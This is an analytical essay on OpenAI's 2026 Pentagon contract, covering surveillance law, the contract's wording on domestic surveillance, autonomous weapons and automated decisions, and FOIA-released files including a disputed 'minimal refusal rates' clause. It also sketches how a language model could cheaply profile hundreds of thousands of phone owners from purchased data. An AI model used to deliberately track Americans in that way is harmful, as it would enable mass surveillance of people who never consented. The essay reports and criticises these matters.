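The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) is narrower, regulating how the government intercepts communications and obtains certain records for foreign intelligence. To target someone in the United States, the government generally needs an order from a special court. Section 702, in force when OpenAI made its deal, let the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual orders, and the government also collected messages that Americans sent to those foreigners. For about a decade, the government used another section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, until Congress stopped it in 2015. Buying a dataset from a broker is not an interception and does not require the FISA court's approval.

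Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, governs most of the intelligence collection that FISA doesn't cover. It lets intelligence agencies collect several kinds of information about Americans under procedures that the attorney general approves. One kind is publicly available information, in which the agencies include data from brokers. However, the Pentagon manual that implements the order forbids collecting information on Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as peaceful protest. A president can rewrite the order without Congress, and Laperruque lists three programs (CO-TRAVELER, Dishfire and SOMALGET) that gathered data on millions of people under it. The contract also cites the National Security Act of 1947, which mostly sets up the intelligence agencies and their duties to Congress and adds little here.

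Together, these laws limit the wiretapping of Americans quite strictly but barely restrict the analysis of purchased records about them. This was the main criticism from Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology (where Laperruque also works). He said that agencies may lawfully buy data from brokers, and that using AI to analyze enough of it may in effect be mass surveillance (Nolan, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026).

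OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan gave the opposite answer on X. When a user asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon get or analyze commercial data at scale, she replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) called her reply false, citing a declassified 2022 government report that describes the Pentagon, among others, buying such data. Jain was right about the law as the government understands it. Mulligan's mistake matters because OpenAI was relying on the law for most of the restrictions on the Pentagon. It also lends some weight to a suggestion by Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, that OpenAI and the Pentagon may understand their contract differently.

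### The February wording on surveillance

Three of the February sentences cover surveillance. Any handling of "private information" for "intelligence activities" must comply with the laws above and with Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The model "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", though only "as consistent with these authorities". The Pentagon may not use it for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law".

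The published text does not define "private information". The government can argue that any record a broker will sell to anyone is publicly available and therefore not private, even a record of clinic visits, which most people would call private. Under that reading, neither of the two sentences that use the phrase would apply to such a record.

The word "unconstrained" is an even weaker limit. The digital rights group EFF asked what it means, "and according to whom?" Almost every government program has some constraint, if only a stated purpose or a supervisor's approval, so the word excludes very little. The phrase "as consistent with these authorities" probably means that the cited laws determine which monitoring is allowed, in which case the sentence adds no restrictions beyond those laws.

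The most useful phrase in the February text is probably "a defined foreign intelligence purpose", because it means an analyst could not use the model to go through private information just to see what Americans were doing. But the requirement covers only "intelligence activities", and the Pentagon might classify similar work as operational planning or base protection.

The law-enforcement sentence restates existing law. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using the military to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. The Insurrection Act is the largest exception, and another statute lets the military share information it gathers during normal operations with the police.

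The February contract language does not explicitly exclude mass domestic surveillance from lawful use, although OpenAI claimed it had "made explicit" that exclusion in the contract. Within days, OpenAI was negotiating better language.

### The March wording

The two March sentences look much more like a ban. The first bars the model from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA. The second clarifies that the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

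The new ban is an improvement because it applies to everything the Pentagon does with the model, while the February rule on private information applied only to intelligence work. It leaves out the word "unconstrained", and because it also leaves out "mass", it protects individual Americans as well as large groups. Most importantly, it explicitly covers both buying and using commercially acquired data.

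Critics focused on the qualifiers. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law at George Washington University, saw two possible meanings in "consistent with applicable laws". The phrase could reinforce the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She thought the overall structure favored the limiting reading, with the Pentagon deciding what the laws mean.

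OpenAI has a good reply to this, although it does not seem to have made it in public. Because the government thinks buying data is lawful, the words about commercial data would have almost no effect if the ban covered only unlawful surveillance, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a contract pointless. The phrase "the Department understands" also helps OpenAI. It is weaker than "this prohibits", but a party that has put its understanding in writing will struggle to argue for a different one later. Tillipman's practical objection still applies. The Pentagon interprets the words when it uses the model, and OpenAI can dispute the interpretation only afterwards, perhaps months or years later.

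The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are harder to defend. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the advocacy group that Senator Warren cited, warned that both words leave room for incidental collection and for analysis of the data collected. Laperruque explained that when agencies buy data under Executive Order 12333, they expect it to include Americans but treat this as incidental because Americans are not the target. His example was US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking. Tillipman wrote that unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to cover such foreseeable results, "intentionally" could negate the prohibition.

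OpenAI's summary on its website leaves out both words. It says the new language makes explicit that its tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance", which is more than the clause provides. The critics are right about bulk data that the Pentagon acquires for a foreign purpose. Their case is weaker when someone later searches that data for a particular American, because that search is deliberate.

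The meaning of "surveillance" is also disputed. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance for a model to build dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. (Carson co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds, The Intercept noted.) But the March text also bans "tracking" and "monitoring", which the cited laws do not generally define, and it mentions the "use" of commercial data. If only collection counted, "procurement" would have been enough. OpenAI has the better reading here, though it could have removed most of the doubt by adding a definition.

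### One dataset, three requests

Suppose the Pentagon buys a month of location records for 300,000 phones in an American city, each identified by an advertising ID. An Army analyst is looking for a foreign intelligence officer who is not a U.S. person and who visited two known addresses. The analyst loads the records and asks an OpenAI model which phones went to both. A week later, the analyst asks the model which phones were at a protest outside city hall, then who owns them and where they went next. The contract probably doesn't cover the purchase under either version, because buying the records doesn't involve using the model.

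| Request | February wording | March wording |
|---|---|---|
| Which phones visited both addresses? | Permits it. The search has a "defined foreign intelligence purpose", and it is not "unconstrained". | Probably permits it. The target is foreign, so "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave the Americans in the data outside the ban. |
| Which phones were at the protest? | Bars it if there is no foreign intelligence purpose, but only if this is an "intelligence activity" and the records are "private information". "Unconstrained" is little help, since the search covers one place and one evening. | Probably bars it if the aim is to find out who protested, through "deliberate", "monitoring" and "use of commercially acquired" information. The Pentagon could reply that searching is not surveillance, or that a list of IDs identifies nobody. |
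| Who owns those phones, and where did they go next? | The same gaps remain, though "unconstrained" begins to matter if the tracking has no end date. | Bars it, unless the Pentagon can argue that it is still only looking for the foreign officer. "Tracking" and "identifiable" both fit. |

The protest request is harder to judge because the answer depends on the analyst's reason for making it. If the analyst only wants to know who turned up, the Pentagon's own manual may also forbid the search, since it would serve only to monitor protected activity. If the analyst thinks the foreign officer was in the crowd, the search again has a foreign intelligence purpose, and the February wording permits it. Under the March wording, the Pentagon could say that the officer is still the target and that everyone else on the list is incidental. The model would return the same list of phones in either case.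 The weakness Tillipman identified is that compliance depends more on how the Pentagon describes a task than on what the task produces.

*Chatrie* could eventually matter more than either version of the contract. Searching for phones that were near city hall one evening closely resembles searching for phones that were near a credit union. If courts extend the ruling to purchased data, the protest search, and perhaps the search for the officer, could be unlawful without a warrant and therefore fall outside "all lawful purposes." Laperruque and Ringrose expect such a case to take years.

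### The missing clause on intelligence agencies

OpenAI published no contract language for its other assurance of 2 March, that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use its services. OpenAI wrote on its website that serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", but Altman wrote on X that it would require "a follow-on modification to our contract", which sounds easier to get. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract. Rozenshtein said that a genuine limit of this kind would be in the contract, not in a tweet.

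Excluding the NSA is valuable if the exclusion is binding. The agency ran the bulk programs Laperruque describes, and he called its exclusion meaningful. But he asked whether staff from an excluded agency could use the models in a joint task force, or have another part of the Pentagon run a search for them. He also asked whether OpenAI meant the exclusion to last. Mulligan had already partly answered that, writing that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

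Mulligan also told a colleague that the contract does not cover the intelligence community's work under Title 50, the part of the US Code that governs much intelligence gathering and covert action. Military operations mostly come under Title 10, and Nolan reported that legal scholars find the two increasingly hard to separate. A unit working under Title 10 could analyze the same purchased data. Jain accepted that excluding Title 50 work limits what the Pentagon can do with the models, "but that doesn't solve the problem".

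### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI's red line excludes any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Under the contract, however, the model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids nothing where no such requirement exists. When OpenAI made the deal, no treaty or federal statute required human control of weapons in general. The clause's effect therefore depends almost entirely on Pentagon policy, mainly Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

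The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The weapon still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, track and rank the candidates. For example, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but telling the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model does not count as selecting a target.

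Directive 3000.09 requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The contract refers to human "control" instead, and that difference could decide a dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon or a human in the loop. A commander can assess the area, decide to deploy the weapon, and let it operate on its own after that. If that is correct, the directive may never "require human control" in the contract's sense, and the ban would apply to very little.

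A lawyer for OpenAI could answer that the parties must have meant something by "human control", and that the directive's standard is the obvious candidate because the next sentence cites the directive. A court might agree. The ban would then cover weapons that leave commanders without an appropriate level of judgment, which the directive already prohibits, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Even on the narrower reading, the ban would still cover some uses. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, for instance, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the clause would apply to those decisions for as long as that remains Pentagon policy.

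The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Directive 3000.09 instead requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, a legal review, trained operators, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. One of the three at the development stage is the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with both AI companies.

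Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. That last exclusion could apply to a language model that reads intelligence reports and sends an officer a list of suggested targets, because the Pentagon might not regard the model as part of a weapon.

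The contract's other provision on weapons is that, under the directive, AI used in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld think this describes existing policy and creates no duty. The provision is also hard to reconcile with a red line that excludes such weapons, because a contract that ruled them out would not need a provision on testing them.

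OpenAI said in its FAQ that the deal would not let the Pentagon use its models to power autonomous weapons. Its main reason was that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, while the contract covers only cloud deployment. It has not published the clause that sets this limit. Based on the language it has published, the critics fairly clearly have the stronger argument, and the March amendment did not address autonomous weapons.

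### High-stakes decisions

The contract covers the red line on automated decisions in half a sentence, under which the model will not "assume other high-stakes decisions" if they "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". Those authorities are most naturally read as the law, regulation and Pentagon policy mentioned in the weapons clause. On that reading, the model is barred from taking over decisions that some rule already reserves for a person.

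The clause about high-stakes decisions might cover a decision to strike, where the rules of engagement leave it to an officer. It might not cover OpenAI's own example, a "social credit" system, because no rule obviously requires a human to approve each citizen's score. The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on federal AI asks for human oversight of "high-impact" uses but exempts national security systems. Such a scheme might well be illegal for other reasons, but then the ban on unlawful purposes would already prohibit it, and the clause would add nothing.

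The verb "assume" narrows the clause further. A model that recommends a decision to a person has not assumed it, even if the person always agrees. The published clause sets no minimum for how carefully a person must review the model's recommendations. Laperruque warned about humans being in the loop "in name only" and cited Israel's Lavender targeting system, whose users spent less than a minute reviewing each target. OpenAI's FAQ defends the red lines on surveillance and weapons but has no entry on this red line.

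### Does the contract fix today's law?

Much of this criticism rests on the Pentagon's power to change its own rules. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the relevant "laws and policies as they exist today", so the current limits would still apply even if the government later relaxed them. When an X user asked Mulligan whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, she answered that OpenAI intended it to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

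The published excerpts do not support her. Howard and Versweyveld explain that contracts that fix the law at a certain date normally do so in an explicit "freezing clause", and the excerpts contain none. They also cite *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), in which the Supreme Court took savings banks' agreement to comply with "all applicable statutes" to include statutes passed later. Jain likewise told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the policies from changing.

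But Howard and Versweyveld's precedents prove less than they suppose. Most concern laws that became stricter, whereas OpenAI is worried about laws becoming looser. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), for example, a couple lost their free lifetime rail passes because Congress had banned such passes. Nothing in *Mottley* prevents the Pentagon from promising not to use a product in a certain way even if Congress later allows it, and such a promise takes no power away from Congress. In *Winstar*, the government lost. It was free to change the law, but it was liable for breaking its promises to the banks. OpenAI could probably have obtained a freeze that at least entitled it to damages if the government broke it, but it doesn't appear to have written one into the sentences it published.

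OpenAI's best textual evidence is that the contract cites Directive 3000.09 as "dtd 25 January 2023". A drafter who wanted whichever version was current would more likely have left the date out. But the date appears only in the sentence about testing. The weapons ban refers to "Department policy" and the surveillance ban to "applicable laws", both without dates. At most, then, the Pentagon promised to keep testing AI weapons to the 2023 standard.

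Mulligan's reading, in which "lawful" means lawful in February 2026, would also oddly imply that a search *Chatrie* made unconstitutional in June might violate the Fourth Amendment without breaching the contract. OpenAI presumably wanted to keep the February limits as a minimum and add any stricter ones that followed, which the contract could have provided for in a sentence or two. Tillipman, more cautious than the other critics, said only that nobody could assess the freeze without the full agreement.

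Change was a realistic possibility. The Arms Control Association interpreted Hegseth's January order as implying that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints, and President Trump signed a new memorandum on national security AI on 5 June.

### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". The comparison is misleading. According to Tillipman's account of federal contracting, a company in a dispute with the government under an ordinary procurement contract typically has to keep working and claim money later. The government can end the contract for its own convenience, but the company has no matching right. The Pentagon also uses "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual procurement rules and give each side whatever termination rights it negotiated. As of March,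 OpenAI had not said which kind of agreement it had. Its claim could be correct, but only if the agreement contains a termination clause that OpenAI did not publish.

Termination would come after the misuse. OpenAI would first have to learn of it, and then show that a search was "deliberate" or that it amounted to "surveillance". The vague wording matters most here, because OpenAI might lose that argument in court and so has good reason to avoid it. Ending the deal would also end every legitimate use, and the government might not allow it. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

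OpenAI's stronger answer is that its safety stack could block a forbidden request before any breach occurred. Tillipman agreed this might be the most meaningful protection available. But she asked which term would prevail if the safety stack refused a lawful request, since the Pentagon may use the model for "all lawful purposes". None of the eight sentences gives OpenAI control over the safety stack or settles that conflict. Mowshowitz thought both sides cared so much about the wording because they believed an "all lawful use" clause would forbid a company from designing its safety stack to refuse lawful requests.

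Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who defended the deal, wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that its true test "is not the contract language" but the safeguards and monitoring the company builds. He may well be right, but if the contract does not protect OpenAI's right to refuse, those safeguards will last only as long as the Pentagon accepts them.

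## The contract files released in court

In March 2026, The Intercept complained that OpenAI and the Pentagon were withholding "the only proof that matters: the contract itself". The news site then sued the Pentagon for it, with help from the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The lawsuit has produced more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to The Intercept's September article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The government blacked out large parts of these pages.

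Neither requester is neutral. The advocacy group had criticized the deal, and The Intercept, as it discloses to readers, has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. The requesters' views and interests are no reason to doubt the documents, which came from the government, but The Intercept chose which lines to quote.

### How a records request works

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency is supposed to decide within 20 working days but often takes far longer. Harper, who holds a chair on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, found that the Pentagon's oldest pending request was nearly 4,400 days old, about 12 years. The Department of War says in its 2026 report on such requests that it applies a "presumption of openness." If an agency misses the deadline, the requester can sue, and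 a federal judge can order the agency to release records on a schedule.

The agency may still withhold properly classified information, information that another statute protects, and a company's confidential business information, among other things. The Supreme Court made the business exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information can now qualify without proof that its release would badly hurt the company's competitive position, if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. The agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected parts, so requesters often receive pages that are mostly blacked out.

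The Intercept reported that the government cited both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it removed descriptions of new work from the contracts. A redaction in these files may therefore hide either a military secret or a term that OpenAI would prefer its competitors not to see. The requesters can challenge redactions in court, where the government has to justify them and the judge can read the originals in private. Judges seldom overrule the government on national security, but claims of business confidentiality are easier to contest.

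### The 2025 agreement

OpenAI's agreement came a month before the joint announcement of July 2025. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a $200 million award from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to OpenAI Public Sector LLC of San Francisco (agreement number HQ0883-25-9-0012), with an estimated completion date of July 2026.

It also describes the award as a "prototype, other transaction agreement". The February deal amended that agreement, so OpenAI has only the termination rights it negotiated. The Intercept's articles on the files quote no termination clause.

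When it made the award, the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998, about 1% of the $200 million ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the procurement record, shows that the total had risen by one dollar when the record last changed, on 31 March 2026. The end date had moved from 15 June 2026 to 15 June 2027, making the term two years. The record shows almost no new money for the classified work, though the Pentagon might be paying for it another way, such as through a cloud provider.

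OpenAI had earned more from a little-noticed contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, than from the prototype agreement. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that the deal, for "AI platform training", was worth $3.5 million. The prototype agreement may still be more valuable in the long run, since the law lets the Pentagon follow a successful, competitively awarded prototype with a production contract without holding another competition. HigherGov lists the prototype agreement as competed.

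Poulson also explained why such deals are hard to find. USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site, leaves out other transaction agreements because they fall outside the procurement regulation. Another federal database did list them, but the Trump administration had begun to phase out anonymous access to it. Even that database would have shown only the agreements' sums and dates, not their terms.

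### What OpenAI agreed to do

When OpenAI announced the pilot in June 2025, it emphasized the Pentagon's administrative work. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that all uses had to comply with the company's usage policies, the kind of condition Hegseth later tried to remove with his "any lawful use" memo. But the Pentagon's award notice mentioned "warfighting" before "enterprise" uses. The released files are closer to the notice, since they show that all four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

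The four agreements share many tasks, and much of the work is exchanging information. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, and they comment on its AI strategies. Their engineers and policy experts also take part in tabletop exercises that simulate real-world scenarios. The contracts provide for the "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

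Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the files cast some doubt on the companies' supposed limits. She pointed out that the companies were still talking about firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. But that term could also cover a supply drone or software that defends a network by itself, neither of which would cross OpenAI's red line. The passages she cites don't show whether OpenAI agreed to work on weapons.

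The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments. The reason given in the contracts is that the labs have a clear view of what is coming next. They probably do, but this also makes their forecasts hard for outsiders to check.

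### The February modifications

OpenAI and the Pentagon change the agreement through numbered modifications. They signed P00003 on 6 February 2026 and P00004, which covers the classified networks, on 27 February. So OpenAI was already expanding its Pentagon work three weeks before the classified deal, although Altman called that deal "rushed".

Altman gave an assurance that serving intelligence agencies would require a further contract modification. That requirement is an obstacle if OpenAI doesn't want to sign, but it would not delay the two parties for long if both were willing, since they signed two modifications in three weeks.

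The main addition that the public can read in P00004 is that OpenAI will place engineers inside the military to help government staff set up and use its system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", which include the combatant commands (the joint headquarters that run military operations, such as Central Command in the Middle East) and the units below them.

OpenAI had listed its "cleared forward-deployed" engineers among the deal's safeguards, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". In the part of P00004 that The Intercept describes, the engineers' job is to make the system work for the military. An engineer could do that and also act as a safeguard, since someone at a headquarters might notice misuse that staff in San Francisco would miss. But the clause as reported doesn't require the engineers to look for misuse or give them the power to stop it. It also only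 permits such postings, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has sent anyone to a command.

Cyber Command is one of the combatant commands, so the wording would allow OpenAI engineers to work there. It is also closely tied to the NSA, which OpenAI says the agreement excludes. Paul Nakasone, now a member of OpenAI's board, once led both at the same time. Poulson noted that OpenAI's training contract with Cyber Command was active on the day the company announced the NSA's exclusion. The contract doesn't contradict that announcement, since Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but it does show that OpenAI can honor the exclusion while working with a command closely tied to the NSA.

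P00004 also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. It might contain the terms most relevant to the senators' questions, such as what OpenAI can monitor and whether it may block a request, but the heading could equally refer to the Pentagon's supervision of the system.

The Intercept found no such section in the papers it has received about xAI and Google. However, the government has not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, where an oversight section would most likely appear. It is therefore too early to tell whether OpenAI won a concession its rivals did not.

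### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The version of P00003 that the government released contains the most contentious words in the files. It required OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines.

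OpenAI had openly offered "custom models for national security" since June 2025, so only the part about refusals was new. Khlaaf thought that phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model". It could also mean something milder, such as a model that accepts lawful military requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes, which an officer planning a lawful strike would see as a defect. The legible text doesn't show which reading is right, because it doesn't quantify "minimal" or describe the requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept. It also makes no exception for OpenAI's red lines.

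OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it before the two sides signed.

The government's account changed several times. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. A few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

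Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Under Secretary Emil Michael, then contacted The Intercept and suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the document might be a draft but wasn't sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation, said he would look into sharing the correct version, and then stopped replying.

Days after the first reversal, the Justice Department lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss later said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The corrected document does not appear to have become public.

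OpenAI's explanation is plausible. The 6 February signatures are on a separate document, which records that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 but doesn't establish which text the signers saw. A records officer could have paired the right signatures with the wrong draft. The lawyer also had little reason to invent a mistake that the other side could expose in court.

But if the Pentagon released a draft by mistake, many people would have had to miss the error. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the released papers is marked as a draft. Pentagon staff cleared this document for release, and the government's lawyer then confirmed it. The Intercept's other article mentions two documents that contain the request for fewer refusals, though the second might come from the same draft.

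OpenAI may also have had a chance to catch the error. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally notify a company before they release business information that it may consider confidential. Nothing public shows whether the Pentagon notified OpenAI, but if it did, OpenAI could have pointed out the wrong version before The Intercept received it.

The final text of P00003 would probably settle the dispute, and both OpenAI and the Pentagon presumably have a copy. Until one of them produces it, the evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI accepted the clause. The two denials also differ in scope. Bliss's statement about "active" contracts would be true even if P00003 had once contained the phrase and P00004 had replaced it. Evans went further, saying that OpenAI never agreed to the phrase.

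Neither of them said how often the military's models refuse requests. P00004 has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but this time the government redacted everything under it. OpenAI still seems to owe the Pentagon special models of some kind, but the public can't read how the contract defines them.

All sides agree that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals, since OpenAI's denial depends on that request having been made. Altman promised his staff that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model comply, but the government could easily agree to that if it expected a model that hardly ever refuses.

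### How the files compare with OpenAI's account

Evans also told The Intercept that the three red lines are "reflected in our signed agreement". No one can yet check this against the files. The Intercept's two articles about the files don't quote the eight sentences that OpenAI published, or the promises that OpenAI would control its safety stack and that the models would run only in the cloud. They also don't mention whether any of these passages are legible or redacted in P00004.

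If the government did redact the sentences OpenAI published, the requesters should have a good case for getting them released, at least where the reason is business confidentiality, because OpenAI has already put them on its website. Releasing them would show whether OpenAI quoted its contract accurately. The surrounding text, including any definition of "surveillance", would be more informative.

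The largest gap in the files is the March amendment, which contained a stronger ban on surveillance and was unsigned when OpenAI announced it. The latest OpenAI document The Intercept describes is from 27 February. A signed amendment would normally be a new modification, perhaps P00005, and the government might have left it out only because its records search ended before the signing.

The procurement record changed on 31 March, four weeks after the announcement. HigherGov doesn't show the reason, which could be the new surveillance terms, the extra year, or a routine update. Evans's statement in September listed the original red lines but did not mention purchased data, so the public evidence for that part of the ban is still OpenAI's own post and Axios's report that the two sides had agreed on the text.

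## What is reported about military practice

No news outlet appears to have reported the military using an OpenAI model to watch Americans or choose a target. Defense agencies have, however, bought data on Americans for years, with no known use of a language model. In 2026, the military also used Anthropic's language model, Claude, for targeting in Iran. OpenAI's models have since moved onto the classified networks where Claude was used for this work, and very little is public about how they are used there.

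### Purchases of data on Americans

The Pentagon was buying data on Americans before it had language models to analyze it. In January 2022, a panel advising the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, finished a report on such purchases. The office declassified it in June 2023. The panel found that the agencies buy a large amount of commercial data, and warned that the data now covers nearly everyone in detail the government could once get only by targeting a particular person. It advised the agencies to start cataloging what they buy, so presumably no complete list existed.

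In early 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought smartphone location data, including data from phones in the United States, without getting warrants. The Intercept noted that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice. Analysts needed special permission to search the American records, which the DIA said it had granted five times in two and a half years. The small number suggests that analysts were not browsing Americans' movements at will, but it is the agency's own count and doesn't show how many people each search covered.

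In December 2023, Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director and now a member of OpenAI's board, made a similar admission in a letter to Wyden. He wrote that the agency buys records of internet traffic, including traffic between computers inside the United States. The records leave out the content of messages but can show which websites someone visited. He added that the NSA did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States. Wyden had held up the confirmation of Nakasone's successor to get the NSA's answer released.

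Both disclosures are firmer evidence than most of the reporting on Iran, because the agencies made them in writing. Wyden went further in March 2026, telling The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analyzed "vast amounts" of Americans' location and browsing data for years. No one has shown that any of this involved language models from OpenAI or any other company.

The connection to language models comes from the Anthropic talks, where the two sides reportedly ended up arguing over bulk commercial data. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can already collect a wide range of personal information, "from social media posts to concealed carry permits". In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an unnamed senior official, giving the government's side, said there was considerable gray area about what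 counts as mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

A customer could make that complaint without planning to spy on anyone. These reports are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of using a model to analyze purchased data. They don't describe a particular program that was ready to use one, and they concern Claude, not ChatGPT.

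### How a language model changes the cost

Purchased databases seldom share an identifier, such as a phone number, that would make them easy to join. A location record has an advertising ID, a property record has a name and address, and a social media post has a username. To connect them, an analyst finds out where the phone is at night, looks up who lives there, works out which member of the household carries it, finds that person's accounts and reads them. Conventional software can do the first two steps for millions of phones. The later steps used to need a person because they involve reading text and judging whether two descriptions fit the same individual. A language model can also do these steps and write up the result.

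The figures in this example are invented but plausible. If an analyst needs four hours per profile, profiling the owners of 300,000 phones takes 1.2 million hours, or about 600 people working for a year. If a model instead reads 50,000 tokens per person (tokens are the word fragments by which companies price their models) at $2 per million tokens, each profile costs 10 cents and all 300,000 cost $30,000. Even if these figures are wrong by a factor of ten, labor would no longer be the main limit on what an agency can do with data it already owns.

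The model would also make mistakes at the same scale. If it matched 2% of the phones to the wrong person, 6,000 people would have somebody else's movements in their files. Checking the files by hand would require much of the labor that the model had saved. OpenAI's models and those of its main competitors could do this kind of work.

### Claude in the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump banned Claude and OpenAI announced its deal. US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence on a single map from which users can plan strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven drew on 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024. Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions.

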